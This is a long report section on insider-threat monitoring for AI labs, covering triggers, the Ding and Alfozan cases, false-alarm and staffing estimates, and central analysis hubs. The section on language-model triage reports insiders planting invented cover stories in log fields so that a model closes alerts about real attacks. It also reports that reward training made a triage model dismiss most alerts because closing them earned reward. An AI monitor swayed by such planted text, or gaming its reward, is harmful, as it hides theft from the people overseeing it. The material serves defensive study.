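All four capture methods can transfer to a private lab. They require control of the machines and proper notice, but no security clearances or government powers.

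| Method | Weight enclave | Ordinary office laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | Record terminal sessions wherever people can type commands. | Leave off, except under focused observation. |
| Screen capture | Use at workstations where people approve code or view results. | Leave off, except under focused observation. |
| Application content | Record submitted code, notebook blocks, approvals and model requests constantly. | Collect metadata first, and content only with a specific reason. Exclude personal services. |
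| File shadowing | Track every copy and conversion constantly, on servers and storage as well as workstations. | Track the lab's sensitive files constantly. |

In the earlier example of a lab with 3,000 employees, the lab records laptops in full only for the 90 people who handle the weights or administer the systems. Even for them, it should add keystroke capture last, because file tracking, individual accounts and separate identities for agents would reveal more about a theft of weights and collect far fewer private messages.

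## Setting triggers and testing them against AI company cases

The example lab records 90 people in full, which produces 720 hours of activity every working day. Analysts can review only a small part of that, which they select using triggers, the rules that raise alerts.

Two criminal cases show what an AI company's triggers would have to catch. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded confidential files to a personal account for almost a year, and Google did not discover the uploads until months after they stopped. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room.

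### What a trigger contains

A trigger has five parts. Suppose a lab wants to know when someone copies restricted documents to a USB drive:

- **Data source:** the laptop's log of files written to external drives.
- **Condition:** someone copies a document marked as restricted.
- **Threshold:** they copy more than 20 of these documents within an hour.
- **Exemptions:** the copying belongs to a transfer that a manager has approved.
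- **Action:** an analyst reviews the event the same day.

The CNSS instruction on audit logs is a good place to find data sources. Besides ordinary events such as logons, it lists events that suggest a violation, including running an unauthorised program, using administrator powers after hours and disabling the audit system. Some of these hardly need a threshold. For example, a single attempt to disable the audit system justifies an alert, even though an administrator repairing the logging software would also trigger it.

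Exemptions need the most care, because a thief can use them to avoid detection. A lab should exempt a specific job for a limited time, since exempting a person would cover everything that person does. The lab also needs current staff records. The NITTF notes that basic details such as job title, location and start date can explain an apparently odd event. For example, an engineer who suddenly opens another team's files may have just joined that team.

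The action a trigger sets off should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Blocking a suspicious email delays the sender by a few minutes, but blocking a storage system in the middle of a training run could waste a lot of expensive computing. For weak signals, the system can add an entry to the person's record, which an analyst reads only if something else happens.

### Fixed rules and normal behaviour

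A fixed rule applies the same limit to everyone. It works from the first day and is easy to explain to an employee or a court. The difficulty is choosing a limit that suits people with very different jobs.

The alternative is a behavioural baseline, which compares people with their own past activity or their team's. Suppose one engineer reads an average of 40 gigabytes a day from storage, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the daily figure varies) of 10 gigabytes. A limit three standard deviations above the average would be 70 gigabytes. A colleague who converts models to other formats averages 3,000 gigabytes with a standard deviation of 800, so the same formula gives a limit of 5,400. A fixed limit of 1,000 gigabytes would flag the colleague almost every day but would not flag the first engineer for reading 800 gigabytes, 20 times their usual amount.

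The baseline is better for the first engineer. But the colleague could copy a two-terabyte model on top of an average day's work and stay 400 gigabytes below the limit. Baselines therefore protect least against the heaviest users, who are often the people with direct access to the weights.

Baselines have other weaknesses. A new employee has no history, so the lab has to compare them with their team. Someone who increases their reading gradually raises their own limit, and if they were already stealing when the lab measured the baseline, the theft looks normal. Research activity has quiet weeks and a few extremely busy days, so a limit based on a percentile (for example, the busiest 1 per cent of days) is usually better than one based on standard deviations.

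A lab should use fixed rules for actions that are rarely legitimate, such as sending weights outside the company. Baselines are more useful for ordinary actions that become suspicious only in unusual amounts.

### Three triggers for a lab

The numbers in these examples are starting points that a lab would need to adjust.

| Trigger | If | Unless | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unusual reading from weight storage** | An account reads more in a day than anyone in the same role has in the past 90 days, or more than one terabyte in 30 days | A registered job accounts for the amount | Alert an analyst immediately, and pause the reading if nobody can explain it within 30 minutes |
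| **Export outside an approved job** | A protected file, or anything made from one, is about to leave the lab's approved systems | An approved job names the file, the destination and the time | Block the transfer and alert an analyst |
| **Searches unrelated to the person's role** | In one week, a person looks for restricted material from more than three projects outside their team, and does so more than 99 per cent of people in similar jobs | They changed teams in the past 60 days, or a project's owner invited them | Add an entry to the record, and alert an analyst only if another trigger fires within 90 days |

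The 30-day limit in the unusual-reading trigger is meant to catch slow theft. A thief who stayed below it would need about two months to copy two terabytes. But a researcher who compares ten saved versions of a two-terabyte model reads 20 terabytes in an afternoon, which can set off an alert if the job wasn't registered correctly. A program that crashes and restarts eight times may also set off alerts by reading the same weights each time. Counting each file only once would remove the alerts from restarts, but not the one from the comparison.

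The export trigger is the most useful of the three, because few people have a good reason to send weights out of the lab. It still misfires when an engineer moves a job to another data centre because the approved one is full, or when a slow transfer runs past its end time. It could also block a researcher from sending a university colleague a chart of the model's internal activity, since the chart comes from the weights. The lab could let a second person approve such transfers within minutes. A general exemption for small files would let research secrets through.

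**Searches.** Researchers often look outside their own projects. Someone whose training run keeps failing might read how four other teams solved the same problem, and a safety researcher may have to examine everyone's work. A coding agent could open hundreds of files to answer one question, so the lab should count its searches separately from the person's. The 99 per cent condition also produces entries even when no one is stealing. Among 400 engineers, up to four could meet it every week. This trigger alone is too weak to justify an investigation.

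### Legal review and statistical refinement

The NITTF advises insider threat programmes to work closely with their agency's lawyers so that triggers are legal and within policy. A lab's lawyers should review each trigger before the lab uses it. They might object to a trigger that flags travel to China only for people born there, or one that fires when an employee gathers evidence to report wrongdoing. A trigger based on where someone logs in from is easier to defend if it applies to everyone.

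The NITTF reports that more advanced programmes use statistical and mathematical reviews when they develop and deploy triggers. These reviews help them refine the rules and stop collecting data that is not useful. Some programmes also ask behavioural scientists to help refine the triggers.

A lab can first run a new trigger on the past 90 days of logs without alerting anyone. Suppose the trigger for unusual file reading fires 60 times, and analysts find that restarted programs caused 45 of the alerts. The lab changes the rule to count each file once and runs it again, which leaves 15 alerts. It then adds records of a simulated theft to the logs to check that the changed rule still detects real copying.

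The lab should repeat the review every few months, because new projects change what is normal. If a trigger has never helped an analyst, the lab should consider removing it and any recording done only for that trigger. Reviewers will also want to know each trigger's precision, the share of its alerts that point to real misconduct. The people being monitored should not learn the exact thresholds.

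### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued periodically until 2 May 2023, by which time he had taken more than 1,000 files.

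The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. They would help a competitor build the computers to train its own models, though they were not model weights. Ding did not tell Google that a Chinese start-up had offered him a job as its chief technology officer during the same period, or that he had later founded his own company in Shanghai.

Google already had much of what a lab would want from a monitoring programme. Its data loss prevention system monitored certain transfers, and it logged uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It combined login locations with door records, and its "Impossible Location Signal" alerted the security team if someone appeared to be in two places at once. In a March 2024 press release, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, the US Department of Justice alleged that copying through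 Apple Notes had evaded the data loss prevention system.

Google did detect a later upload, which Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while he was in China. He told a Google investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files, and he resigned on 26 December.

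Three days later, Google learned that Ding had presented his company at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was about 19 months old. Security camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office on three days when he was in China.

A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, after an 11-day trial. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the seven convictions for economic espionage because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google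 engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding also has to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

A lab with better triggers could have had several chances to stop him:

| Date | Event | What could have raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | First upload to a personal account | A fixed rule against uploads from company laptops to personal accounts |
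| May 2022 to May 2023 | Repeated copying into Apple Notes | Application content capture, or file tracking that follows copied text |
| 2 December 2023 | Upload from China to a second account | The same fixed rule, or the login location. Google detected this one. |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | A colleague scans Ding's badge in the United States | A comparison of door records and login locations, if Ding was connected from China |
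| 8 December 2023 | Ding signs the deletion statement | A search of all his earlier uploads |

The simplest rule, flagging any upload to a personal cloud account, would have given the earliest warning. Google later found Ding's uploads in his network history, so it had already logged them and did not need keystrokes or screenshots to catch him. The rule would have to distinguish personal accounts from work accounts on the same service, which may be difficult at a company whose staff use its own cloud products all day. It would also flag people who were only saving a payslip or a holiday photo.

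Of the three sample triggers, only the one for exports might have worked in Ding's case, because he did not touch weight storage and his job gave him a reason to read the documents. The export trigger would have fired only if the lab's file tracking had connected each PDF to the original document. The PDFs were new files with new hashes, so the software would have had to follow the text through the clipboard and into Apple Notes. A baseline for upload volume might not have helped, because a thousand files over 346 days averages about three a day, although he probably uploaded more on some days.

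The search on 8 December could have made the biggest difference. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. If Google had searched his full history when it first questioned him, it might have found the earlier uploads before he downloaded the files. When an alert shows someone moving files to a personal account, a lab should check everything that person has uploaded, as far back as the logs go, and suspend their access until the check is finished.

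Endpoint monitoring could not have recorded the investor meetings in China or the download to Ding's own computer. It would also have missed the job offer, unless he read the emails on a company device. It doesn't record badge scans either, and the badge reader could not show that the wrong person was holding the badge. Google discovered the full theft only after it learned about the conference.

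### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The FBI's case against Alfozan concerns a physical recorder, and OpenAI has found no sign that he took computer files. He is charged with one count of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations under the Wiretap Act, which also limits how employers monitor their staff. The case has not gone to trial, and he is presumed innocent.

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that about six weeks before the alleged recording, he asked an internal AI productivity tool which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. Between 24 and 30 September 2026, someone designed an audio recorder using a chatbot account linked to his wife. The prompts asked for live listening, an encrypted memory card and recording that started when people spoke. Prosecutors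 attribute these prompts to Alfozan and have not charged his wife.

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden the thumb-sized circuit board, which had a microphone and a memory card, in toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The company could not recover or decrypt any files from the card, so it is unclear whether the device recorded a conversation.

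The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near it on several days in September. OpenAI told reporters that it used its own AI models to study the device and identify the employee who had planted it. It also installed a camera in the room, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, he left a bag in a printer room, and security staff found a second recording board inside.

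ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) includes a statement from OpenAI that it had no indication the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI dismissed him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October.

A judge first ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, after prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). He was later released on bond (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 25 November 2026). His lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case.

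If the allegations are true, the earliest possible warning came from the questions to the workplace tool in August. Application content capture and the tool's own log would both have recorded them. But the sample trigger for unrelated searches would not have fired, because the size of a meeting room is not restricted information. A lab could write a rule to flag questions about where executives meet, but the rule would also flag new employees, recruiters and anyone arranging a visit, so it should only add an entry to the record. Gioino asked OpenAI whether the questions had alerted the company before it found the device, but had received no answer when the article appeared.

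The next chance was in late September, when someone designed and programmed the recorder. A sensor could have captured the chatbot prompts only if he had typed them on a company laptop rather than his own computer, and even then many labs would deliberately exclude a spouse's personal account from capture. If he had connected the circuit board to a company laptop to program it, a rule for unknown USB devices could have raised an alert. The published allegations do not establish that he did either on a company machine.

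Once the recorder was in the television, endpoint monitoring had almost no chance of finding it, because the device had its own microphone and memory and the prompts asked for a USB connection that supplied only power. Finding it required searching the room or watching it with a camera. A scan for unfamiliar wireless devices might also have worked if live listening was on. For rooms where people discuss a lab's most valuable secrets, regular searches and a ban on personal electronics would be more useful than another trigger on laptops.

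### Why two cases cannot give a detection rate

These two cases are public because somebody noticed something, so they don't show that AI companies catch most insiders or that the triggers above would catch half of them. The companies detected every attempt if these were the only two, but only 10 per cent if insiders made another 18 that nobody noticed. Nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts went undetected, and the companies may not know either.

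Hindsight also makes the triggers look better than they are, because a rule against uploading PDFs to a personal account is easy to write after reading how Ding did it. The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet the first uploads went unnoticed for about 19 months. An employee trained by an intelligence service would probably be harder to catch. Neither case involved model weights, so they don't test how well the trigger for unusual reading would work.

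A lab can learn more by testing its triggers without warning the analysts. It could ask a few trusted employees to remove harmless marked files by different routes, such as a script, a personal account, a coding agent or text pasted into a notes application. If the triggers caught 12 of 20 attempts, the measured detection rate would be 60 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate for those routes could plausibly be between about 36 and 81 per cent. A real thief might also choose a route the lab had not tested.

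## Estimating false alarms, staffing and storage

A lab can plant harmless files to measure how many thefts its triggers catch. It also needs to know how many innocent people the triggers flag, because analysts will spend most of their time on those alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

The formula for a trigger's precision is:

Precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

A trigger's precision, the share of its alerts that are true, depends heavily on the base rate, or how common misconduct is. Suppose a lab monitors 2,000 people for 250 working days a year, or 500,000 person-days, and one insider steals files on 10 of those days. A trigger that fires on 80 per cent of the theft days produces 8 true alerts. If it also fires on 1 per cent of the other person-days, it produces about 5,000 false alerts, and its precision is 8 ÷ 5,008, or 0.16 per cent.

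There are about 50,000 innocent employee-days for every bad one, so a trigger with a 1 per cent error rate would produce about 500 false alerts for each bad day. For half of the alerts to be real, the trigger could produce only 8 false alerts a year, or one per employee every 250 years.

The table repeats the calculation for a lower false-alarm rate and for an enclave of 150 people, with an assumed review time of 30 minutes per alert.

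| People monitored | False-alarm rate per day | True alerts a year | False alerts a year | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 8 | About 5,000 | 0.16% | 2,500 hours |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 8 | About 500 | 1.6% | 250 hours |
| 150 | 1% | 8 | About 375 | 2.1% | 190 hours |
| 150 | 0.1% | 8 | About 38 | 18% | 23 hours |

The enclave does better only because the example places the same insider in it. If the thief were one of the other 1,850 people, the enclave's triggers would produce no true alerts.

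The assumption of one insider a year also overstates the trigger's precision. If a lab had one insider every ten years, precision at the 1 per cent rate would be about 0.016 per cent over the decade, and in nine of those years every alert would be false.

The lab needs to catch the insider on only one of the ten days. If each day were an independent chance, a stricter trigger that caught only 30 per cent of bad days would still have a 97 per cent chance of firing at least once in ten days. A lab can therefore often accept a lower daily detection rate in return for fewer false alarms. But the days may not be independent, because an insider who has found a route that the trigger doesn't cover can use it every day. An insider might also copy everything in one night, which would leave the lab only one chance to detect it.

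Labs should also be careful with the phrase "false positive rate", because a supplier could truthfully advertise a low rate for a system whose alerts are almost all false. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) defines it as the share of harmless cases that a system wrongly flags, which is 1 per cent in the first row of the table. Others use it for the share of alerts that are false, which is 99.84 per cent in the same row.

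### How many analysts a lab needs

Thirty minutes per alert is an average. If analysts close 90% of alerts in five minutes and spend four hours on each of the rest, the average is 28.5 minutes. At 30 minutes each, 5,000 alerts a year take 2,500 hours, or about 1.4 analysts working 1,800 hours each.

That staffing is affordable, but it covers only one trigger. Ten triggers with the same false-alarm rate would need about 14 analysts, unless several of them fired on the same events. Some alerts also need a response at night. For example, the sample trigger for unusual reading from weight storage pauses a job if nobody can explain the reading within 30 minutes. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes about five people, however few alerts there are.

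The work is also monotonous. In the first row of the table, an analyst would close 625 false alerts for every real one and might reasonably come to expect each new alert to be false. The NITTF warns that large amounts of irrelevant data can bury important details and obscure patterns, and it recommends regularly reviewing what each source contributes.

Security operations centres, the teams that handle a company's security alerts, often appear to be overloaded. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on alert triage by groups of AI agents, describes teams that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites research that put the share of false alarms near 99 per cent, and industry reports that put it at 40 to 45 per cent. The 99 per cent figure comes from a qualitative study of analysts' perspectives, which is weaker evidence than a count of alerts. Because these teams deal mostly with outside attacks,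 which are far more frequent than insider theft, a lab's insider triggers could easily produce a higher share of false alarms than either estimate.

### Storage

Screenshots take up most of the space. If the software saves one 200-kilobyte image every 10 seconds of an eight-hour day, it stores 2,880 images, or 576 megabytes, per person each day. For 2,000 people over 250 days, that comes to 288 terabytes.

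| What the lab keeps for a year | Per person per day | 2,000 people | 150 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots every 10 seconds | 576 MB | 288 TB | 21.6 TB |
| Activity metadata, at DTEX's figure | 5 MB | 2.5 TB | 0.19 TB |
| Keystrokes (20,000 a day, at 20 bytes each with the time) | 0.4 MB | 0.2 TB | 0.015 TB |

Suppose storage costs $20 per terabyte per month and an analyst costs the lab $200,000 a year, including benefits and equipment. Keeping a year of screenshots for all 2,000 people would cost about $69,000 a year. Reviewing the alerts from one trigger with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would cost about $280,000, and reviewing those from ten such triggers would cost about $2.8 million.

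Under these assumptions, review costs more than storage once the triggers together flag more than about 0.25 per cent of person-days. Storage could cost more than review at a lab with very few false alarms, or at one that saved an image every second, which would raise the storage bill to about $690,000. Keeping the images for five years would eventually require five times the space.

The main reason to limit the recordings is probably the risk of theft and misuse, not the cost of storage. A lab that trains leading models can afford to store 288 terabytes, but it would also have to protect half a million days of its employees' screen recordings.

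### What agencies spend

Official audits report some actual costs, though mostly for organisations much larger than a lab. The smallest programme they describe is NASA's, which had one full-time government employee and two contractors who supported the monitoring, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Insider Threat Program* (2022). The NITTF had certified in 2018 that the programme met all 26 minimum standards.

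NASA managed with three people because its programme covered only classified systems, and the vast majority of NASA's systems are unclassified. Officials saw benefits in expanding the programme but lacked the staff, technology and money. They favoured starting with the systems and people at greatest risk, much as a lab might start with the enclave that holds its model weights. The NITTF has seen other government programmes range from a single manager to central teams with dozens of officers.

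GAO's May 2023 audit of the Department of Energy, *Nuclear Security*, reports that the department's insider threat office had an average budget of $3 million a year from 2018 to 2022, half of which paid for contractor support. The department's total spending on insider threats was higher, because the analysis centre had a separate budget that the department considers sensitive, and other offices contributed staff without reporting the cost.

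An official told the GAO that the analysis centre needed another $50 million for software licences and hardware, and $5 million to hire 20 more analysts over five years. The money would bring monitoring of classified networks up to the minimum standards and extend it to all unclassified ones. The $5 million would provide only $50,000 a year per analyst if all 20 started at once, so the figure probably assumes gradual hiring or leaves out some costs.

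The $50 million includes software licences as well as hardware, and the audit gives no separate price for storage, so these requests don't necessarily contradict the estimate that people cost more than disks. A lab should therefore budget for software as a third large expense.

The department's monitoring contractor quoted three prices for five years of software, hardware and staff together:

| Users covered | Five-year price | Price per user per year |
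|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | About $40 million | $400 |
| 50,000 | About $54 million | $216 |
| 100,000 | About $68 million | $136 |

The price per user falls quickly as the number of users grows, which suggests that much of the cost is fixed. A lab buying a similar service for 2,000 people would probably pay more than $400 per person a year, or over $800,000 in total. A lab monitoring 150 people would pay less in total but even more per person.

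Labs may also struggle to say what they already spend. Energy officials told the GAO that most security measures protect against both insiders and outsiders, so they couldn't easily separate the cost of protecting against insiders. The officials also did not know how many stand-alone classified networks the department had. The NITTF's *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* recommends a dedicated budget line for staff, analysis and technology, and also recommends measuring whether the programme meets its objectives.

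Neither audit reports how many alerts the programmes produced or how many were real, but both show that careless mistakes are much more common than spying. The Department of Energy reported about 250 unclassified insider-related incidents in 2017 and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were unintentional, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system. NASA recorded 1,103 cases of improper computer use in 2020, up from 249 in 2017, and the most common was a failure to protect sensitive information.

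A lab's precision will therefore look much higher if it counts mistakes as true alerts. Finding mistakes is useful, since a copy of the weights left on a test server is dangerous even if someone left it there by accident. But a lab should count mistakes and deliberate theft separately, because otherwise a trigger that flags hundreds of careless engineers could appear to be good at detecting theft.

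### How well detection systems perform in tests

Companies rarely publish their detection results, so researchers often use simulated ones. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company based on Google's public descriptions of its systems. The simulated company has 200 people, 343 devices and about 415,000 logged events a day. The 26 types of attack include insiders misusing emergency access and people copying model weights, for example by having a personal job load a production model.

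| Method | Attacks found | False alerts a day | Daily review time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns applied to single events | 73% | 4,640 | 2,320 hours |
| Behavioural baselines | 56% | 317 | 159 hours |
| Rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 60% | 62 | 31 hours |
| Combined signals from linked people, devices and services | 71% | 19 | 9.5 hours |

At a company of 200 people, reviewing every alert from the fixed patterns would take 290 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Combining signals detected almost as many attacks and produced less than half a per cent as many false alerts.

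The combined method, which Canale calls tuned graph fusion, gives each person, device and service a risk score between 0 and 1. Each new signal raises the score, but less if its rule fires often. A signal's weight is w = s ÷ (1 + f/10), where s is the signal's own score and f is the number of times its rule fires each day. A signal that scores 0.8 has a weight of 0.5 if its rule fires six times a day, but 0.07 if it fires 100 times.

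The system then updates the risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Starting from zero, two signals that each weigh 0.5 bring the risk to 0.75, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. Two that weigh 0.07 bring it to only 0.14. The risk halves every six hours. Part of each signal's weight also passes to linked accounts and machines, so an unusual login on a laptop can add to the suspicion about a job the same person starts on a server.

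These links matter most when an attack leaves evidence in several kinds of system. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, the method found 81 per cent of such attacks with the links and 62 per cent after Canale removed them. For attacks visible in only one kind of system, the difference was three percentage points.

Simulating frequent attacks can also make a detector look much more precise than it would be where attacks are rare. Canale's simulated company has about 35 attacks a day. The combined method would detect about 25 of them and raise 19 false alerts a day, so its precision would be around 57 per cent if each detected attack raised one alert. With the same daily false alerts but only one attack a year, precision would fall to about 0.01 per cent.

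Simulated employees are also too alike. Canale used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone is equally active, to compare how unevenly activity is spread. It was 0.05 in the default simulation and between 0.25 and 0.70 in the reference data. Real labs have more people whose normal work looks strange than the simulation does. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when Canale made the simulated people more varied.

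Many insider-threat studies use the CERT data set, which contains simulated records of fictional employees. On this data, Canale's behavioural baselines found 89 per cent of the attacks with 291 false alerts a day, while combined signals found 46 to 47 per cent with 1.5 to 5.4 false alerts a day. This supports the idea that combining signals catches fewer attacks but produces far fewer alerts. It is weaker evidence about real insiders, because the agreement is between two simulations.

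Results were much worse on real data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover 58 days and 1.05 billion login events. They include activity by a red team, authorised testers who act as attackers. The rules for unusual logins fired 32,000 times a day, because employees regularly log in to machines they haven't used before. Even with a limit of 100 false alerts a day, Canale's methods found red-team activity only once. The data contain only one kind of log and no tables linking people to their devices, so a lab with fuller records might do better.

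The combined method is also weak against new attacks. When Canale tested it on attack types written after the rules were finished, the share it detected fell from 97 to 30 per cent. A lab that adjusts its triggers using the Ding case should expect a similar problem with an insider who behaves differently.

### Using language models to triage alerts

A language model can read an alert and the surrounding records, then either close it or send it to an analyst. Some models have made few errors in published tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised every real attack in one data set and dismissed 46 of 50 false alerts. On another data set, GPT-5 recognised 4 of 5 real attacks and dismissed all 30 false alerts, while GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and older, dismissed only 14 of the 30.

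These tests are small, and newer models have since appeared. Recognising 4 of 5 attacks is compatible with a true rate between about 28 and 99 per cent. The test also gave each model a selected recording of network traffic. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that this does not test whether a model can decide what evidence to look for. It introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test in which the model starts with one alert and has to search a live system of security logs, as an analyst would.

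Canale measured how screening every alert with a model affects attack detection. Two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, removed about 90 per cent of the false alerts. But they also removed every alert for between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected (31 to 44 per cent), so an analyst would never have seen those attacks.

Accuracy is a misleading measure for this task. In the example with 2,000 people, a program that closed every alert without reading it would be right 99.84 per cent of the time. A lab should instead count how many real cases the model closes.

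Insiders can also write explanations for the model to read. Canale had another model invent cover stories and place them in fields that an attacker controls, such as a command line or the stated reason for a request. One story described a debugging tool as authorised for an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, these stories led flash-lite to close 56 per cent of the attacks it had not already dismissed. They worked less often on Gemini 4, which closed 17 per cent after one attempt and no more within four. A real insider might write more convincing stories, because they would know current project names and could cite a genuine ticket number.

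Training a model for the task can make it worse. Canale used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, on a small open model. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack; afterwards it closed 43 to 86 per cent, depending on the run. This is probably because the model received a point for closing a false alert but nothing for sending one to an analyst. Under those rewards, closing an alert has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of an attack is below 40 per cent. In a lab where one alert in 626 is real, a model following that rule would close almost every alert.

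In the safest design in the study, severe or high-risk alerts go straight to analysts, and the model may close other alerts only if it reports at least 90 per cent confidence. With Gemini 4, this cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, saving six hours of review for about $1 in model fees. It lost none of the detected attacks in the first three simulations but lost four in the next three. The complete system found 88 per cent of attacks of the types used to tune its rules but only 17 per cent of attacks of other types, mostly because the earlier stages raised no alert for the attacks it missed.

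### Comparing the remedies

The same example of 2,000 people, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, shows what each remedy could achieve.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor 150 people instead of 2,000 | False alerts fall from 5,000 to 375 a year, and screenshots from 288 to 21.6 TB | Theft by anyone outside the group, or through access the lab has overlooked |
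| Require two independent signals on the same day | False alerts fall to about 50, and true alerts from 8 to 6.4 | Theft that leaves only one trace, or spreads its traces over several days |
| Record screens only after an alert | Storage falls to about 17 TB, with no change in false alerts | What the person did before the alert |
| Let a language model close alerts | False alerts fall to about 500, and true alerts from 8 to 4 or 5 | Unfamiliar attacks and those with a believable cover story |

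Monitoring fewer people is the most dependable remedy when the goal is to protect model weights, because it reduces false alerts, storage and intrusion together. Canale's results support this, since the share of attacks that one combined method found with at most ten false alerts a day fell from 62 to 32 per cent when the simulated company grew tenfold. Monitoring a smaller group is much less useful for protecting research secrets, which hundreds of people may know.

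The estimate for two signals assumes that they are independent. Multiplying two 1 per cent rates then gives 0.01 per cent, or 50 false alerts a year. But a model launch could lead an engineer to read more files, work at night and open other teams' projects, all for good reasons. If one in five false alerts from the first signal coincided with one from the second, 1,000 would remain and precision would be 0.64 per cent instead of 11 per cent. A lab should therefore choose signals that harmless work rarely produces together. A breach of the fixed rule against sending weights outside the company should still raise an alert on its own.

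Staged capture mainly saves storage space. The 17-terabyte estimate is for a lab that keeps metadata on everyone and records a person's screen for five working days after each alert. With 20 false alerts a day, the lab would be recording about 100 people at any time, nearly all of them innocent. Reducing false alarms first would make staged capture far less intrusive.

Automated triage is the cheapest remedy to add but the hardest to check. If the model had closed 4,500 false alerts and three real ones, a random sample of 100 closed alerts would have less than a 7 per cent chance of including any of the real ones. Staged thefts are a better test, especially if the people carrying them out write their own cover stories. An AI lab can run a capable model on its own systems, so it doesn't have to send employees' records to another company.

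A lab should probably apply these remedies in the order the table lists them, and use automated triage only if analysts still cannot keep up. The example lab has 3,000 people and records 90 of them in full. For those 90, ten triggers at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 2,250 false alerts a year. Reviewing them would take roughly 1,100 hours, which one analyst could manage. The lab could train security staff already on duty at night to handle urgent alerts.

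## Combining records in a central analysis hub

An analyst with only monitoring data often cannot tell theft from ordinary work. Agencies therefore set up a hub, a central team that combines that data with personnel, security and other records, and manages the response.

### Why agencies combine records

People also notice things that logs don't record. According to the NITTF, colleagues of spies have admitted after an arrest that they had seen suspicious behaviour and kept quiet. Some thought it unimportant, some did not want to be a "snitch", and others did not know how to report it. A hub gives staff a place to report what they see, and its analysts can compare those reports with the logs.

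A rough calculation shows how much an extra record can help. In the earlier example of 2,000 people, one alert in 626 was real. Suppose the analyst can also check the person's file, and that the records in it are spread as follows (the percentages in the middle columns are invented):

| What the file shows | Share of real alerts | Share of false alerts | Chance that the alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
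| Nothing further | – | – | 0.16% |
| A grievance against the employer | 20% | 10% | 0.32% |
| An undeclared foreign trip | 10% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Both a grievance and an undeclared trip | 2% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| A recent change of job | 10% | 40% | 0.04% |

The starting odds are 1 to 625. An undeclared trip is ten times as common among real alerts as among false ones, so it raises the odds to 10 to 625, or 1.6 per cent. The row for both records assumes they are independent. They may not be, since an unhappy employee could be travelling to job interviews, in which case the true figure would be lower.

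Even with both records, about 97 per cent of these alerts would concern innocent people, so a hub should use combined records to choose which alerts to examine more closely, and never as proof. The grievance adds little, but the job change is as useful as the trip because it lets an analyst close an alert quickly.

### Setting up a hub

The NITTF recommends four steps, which a lab could follow almost unchanged:

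1. **Find out who holds relevant records.** In an agency, these include the security, personnel, IT and counterintelligence offices. A lab would ask its security, personnel, travel and legal teams, and the people who run its computing clusters.
2. **Agree with each office what to share.** The hub and the office work out what each record could reveal, and check that sharing it is lawful. A lab's travel team might share destinations and dates but not the names of relatives on a booking.
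3. **Decide how the records will reach the hub.** Some can arrive automatically, in which case the hub must settle the format and how often they update. For others, analysts need a discreet way to ask, so that a request doesn't start a rumour about someone.
4. **Choose the staff.** The hub can have its own full-time analysts, borrow people from other offices, or rely on part-time liaisons.

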